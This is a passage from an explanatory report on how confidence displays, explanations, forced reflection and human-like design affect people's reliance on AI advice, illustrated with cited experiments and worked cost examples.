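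Feedback also has to arrive in time. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the true answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy over a few rounds. But the paper points out that people who act on financial or career advice may wait years to learn whether it was good, and that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

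### Showing how confident the machine is

A display of confidence can do what a general accuracy figure cannot, which is to raise trust in some answers and lower it in others. Suppose a matcher is right 90 percent of the time, a check costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs 20. The trust threshold is 0.95, so the officer should check every match, at a cost of 1 each. Now suppose the screen marks three-quarters of the matches as "high confidence". Of these, 99 percent are right, compared with 63 percent of the rest. She should accept the first kind unchecked and check the others, which costs on average

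0.75 × 0.01 × 20 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40.

The matcher is no more accurate than before, but her average cost has fallen by more than half.

Language models have information about how likely their answers are to be correct that their ordinary wording does not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

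Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected people's ratings. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the models' internal confidence, the researchers selected the cases in which it already did. In those cases, people's ratings were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

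However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Matched wording improved only ratings, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better one. It might improve decisions where people can ask an expert or run a test.

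Being able to check is not always enough either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
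|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Red highlighting on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more, although a warning should make them agree less. Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change. Participants' confidence in the model's answers did not differ between the groups, so reliance rose without a measurable rise in trust. Perhaps the highlights made the unmarked words seem reliable.

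People who saw scores for each step of the reasoning agreed with the model about as often as the group with no display. But they searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in that group, and felt less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Relying on a model's estimate of its own reliability is risky, because language models are often confident even when they are wrong. The three displays used different methods to calculate uncertainty and different graphics to show it, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences between groups.

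Small changes in wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Explaining the answer

Designers often hope that explanations will help people catch a machine's mistakes. An explanation can do this by making an answer easier to check. But people can also take an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent, and then they will trust it more whether or not the explanation is any good.

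Steyvers and colleagues' results on explanation length fit the second possibility. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were long.

Explanations often have little effect on trust. In their speed-dating experiments, Ahn and colleagues gave some participants a chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions in general, and others a chart of the facts that influenced its prediction for the couple in question. Neither chart reliably changed how much weight participants gave the AI's predictions, and neither made their final predictions more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty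 and no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the AI about equally.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance as a choice people make by weighing benefits against drawbacks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in the 2022 paper's five studies, which included 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

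The cost rule predicts this without any change in trust. Suppose the face matcher circles a scar in the passport photograph that should also be on the traveller's face. The officer can now check the match in a few seconds. If this lowers the cost of a check from 1 to 0.2 while a wrong acceptance still costs 20, her threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99. She should check more matches, even though she trusts the software as much as before. A chart of which facial features generally affect the software's results would not save her any work.

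### Making people think first

Forced reflection changes the procedure instead of the information. Researchers call such procedures cognitive forcing functions, which may, for example, require people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that this design is used because people who see the AI's answer first tend to anchor on it and never form their own judgement.

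In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75 percent of cases. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with its stated confidence. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient.

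| | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 | 3.72 | – |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent. People who were made to reflect caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good suggestions. On the questions the AI got wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. On the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement, forced reflection did not clearly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

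The difference in trust ratings was small and could be due to chance. Forced reflection therefore seems to have worked mainly through effort or attention, although people who trusted the AI more did follow more of its wrong suggestions. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, and participants found the forced procedures more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants also disliked these procedures. One researcher quoted in the article expects people to abandon consumer products that demand this kind of effort, but thinks doctors and lawyers might tolerate it.

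More recent results are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and some had to do both. A fourth group was asked to do neither.

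People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, and neither differed clearly from the group with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate verdicts. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they rejected sound drafts. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the procedure under which people accepted the most flawed drafts.

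Forced reflection can fail with more serious decisions too. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three procedures for forcing reflection did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The procedures were least effective for people who don't much enjoy mental effort.

Answering first lets people compare the machine's answer with their own. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people disagreed with an AI in 206 cases. They switched to its answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36 percent of the time when they were most confident. Relying on confidence in this way helps only if people are more often right when they feel sure. An officer who is confident but wrong about a face will reject the matcher's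 answer even when it is correct.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that people judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, and that a fixed rule combine the two judgements. At the invented second desk, the trusting officer made 69 errors and the doubting officer made 73. If each instead rated how different a face looks and software applied the best criteria to her rating, either would make 54 errors, whatever she thought of the matcher. But an officer who knows software will make the final decision may put less effort into her rating.

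### A human-like manner

Forcing people to reflect changes how hard they think but has little effect on their trust. Giving a machine a name, a face or a friendly way of talking could change their trust with little effect on how hard they think, since these features provide no evidence about accuracy and do not make checking any easier. Jacovi and colleagues would call any trust gained this way unwarranted.

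In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested 1,256 people's responses to versions of an AI financial adviser with different human-like features. They distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement that the adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, a feeling that it cares. Participants who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more in both ways, which led them to see less risk in following its recommendations.

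People who knew little about finance saw a more human-like adviser as more competent and its advice therefore as less risky, while those who knew a lot saw its advice as riskier. Reani and colleagues note that people may find an informal style friendly but unprofessional, particularly in finance. They also describe older research in which human eyes on gambling machines made the machines seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful.

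These results are better evidence about ratings than about behaviour. The analysis used participants' ratings of how human-like the adviser seemed, rather than the version they saw, so people who liked the adviser for other reasons may have rated it highly on everything. The ratings of trust and risk also overlap. Unlike Mayer and colleagues, Reani and colleagues define perceived risk as the risk of following this particular adviser, and someone who thinks the adviser is competent will almost automatically rate its advice as less risky.

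A human-like manner may also have less effect when the machine performs badly. Ahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahr and colleagues in which human-like explanations did not raise trust in general but did raise it in a highly accurate model. That would limit the harm if people can see how accurate the model is. A novice investor often cannot, and a friendly manner could make her more willing to follow a bad adviser as well as a good one. Reani and colleagues' model ends with perceived risk, so it does not show whether anyone invested differently.
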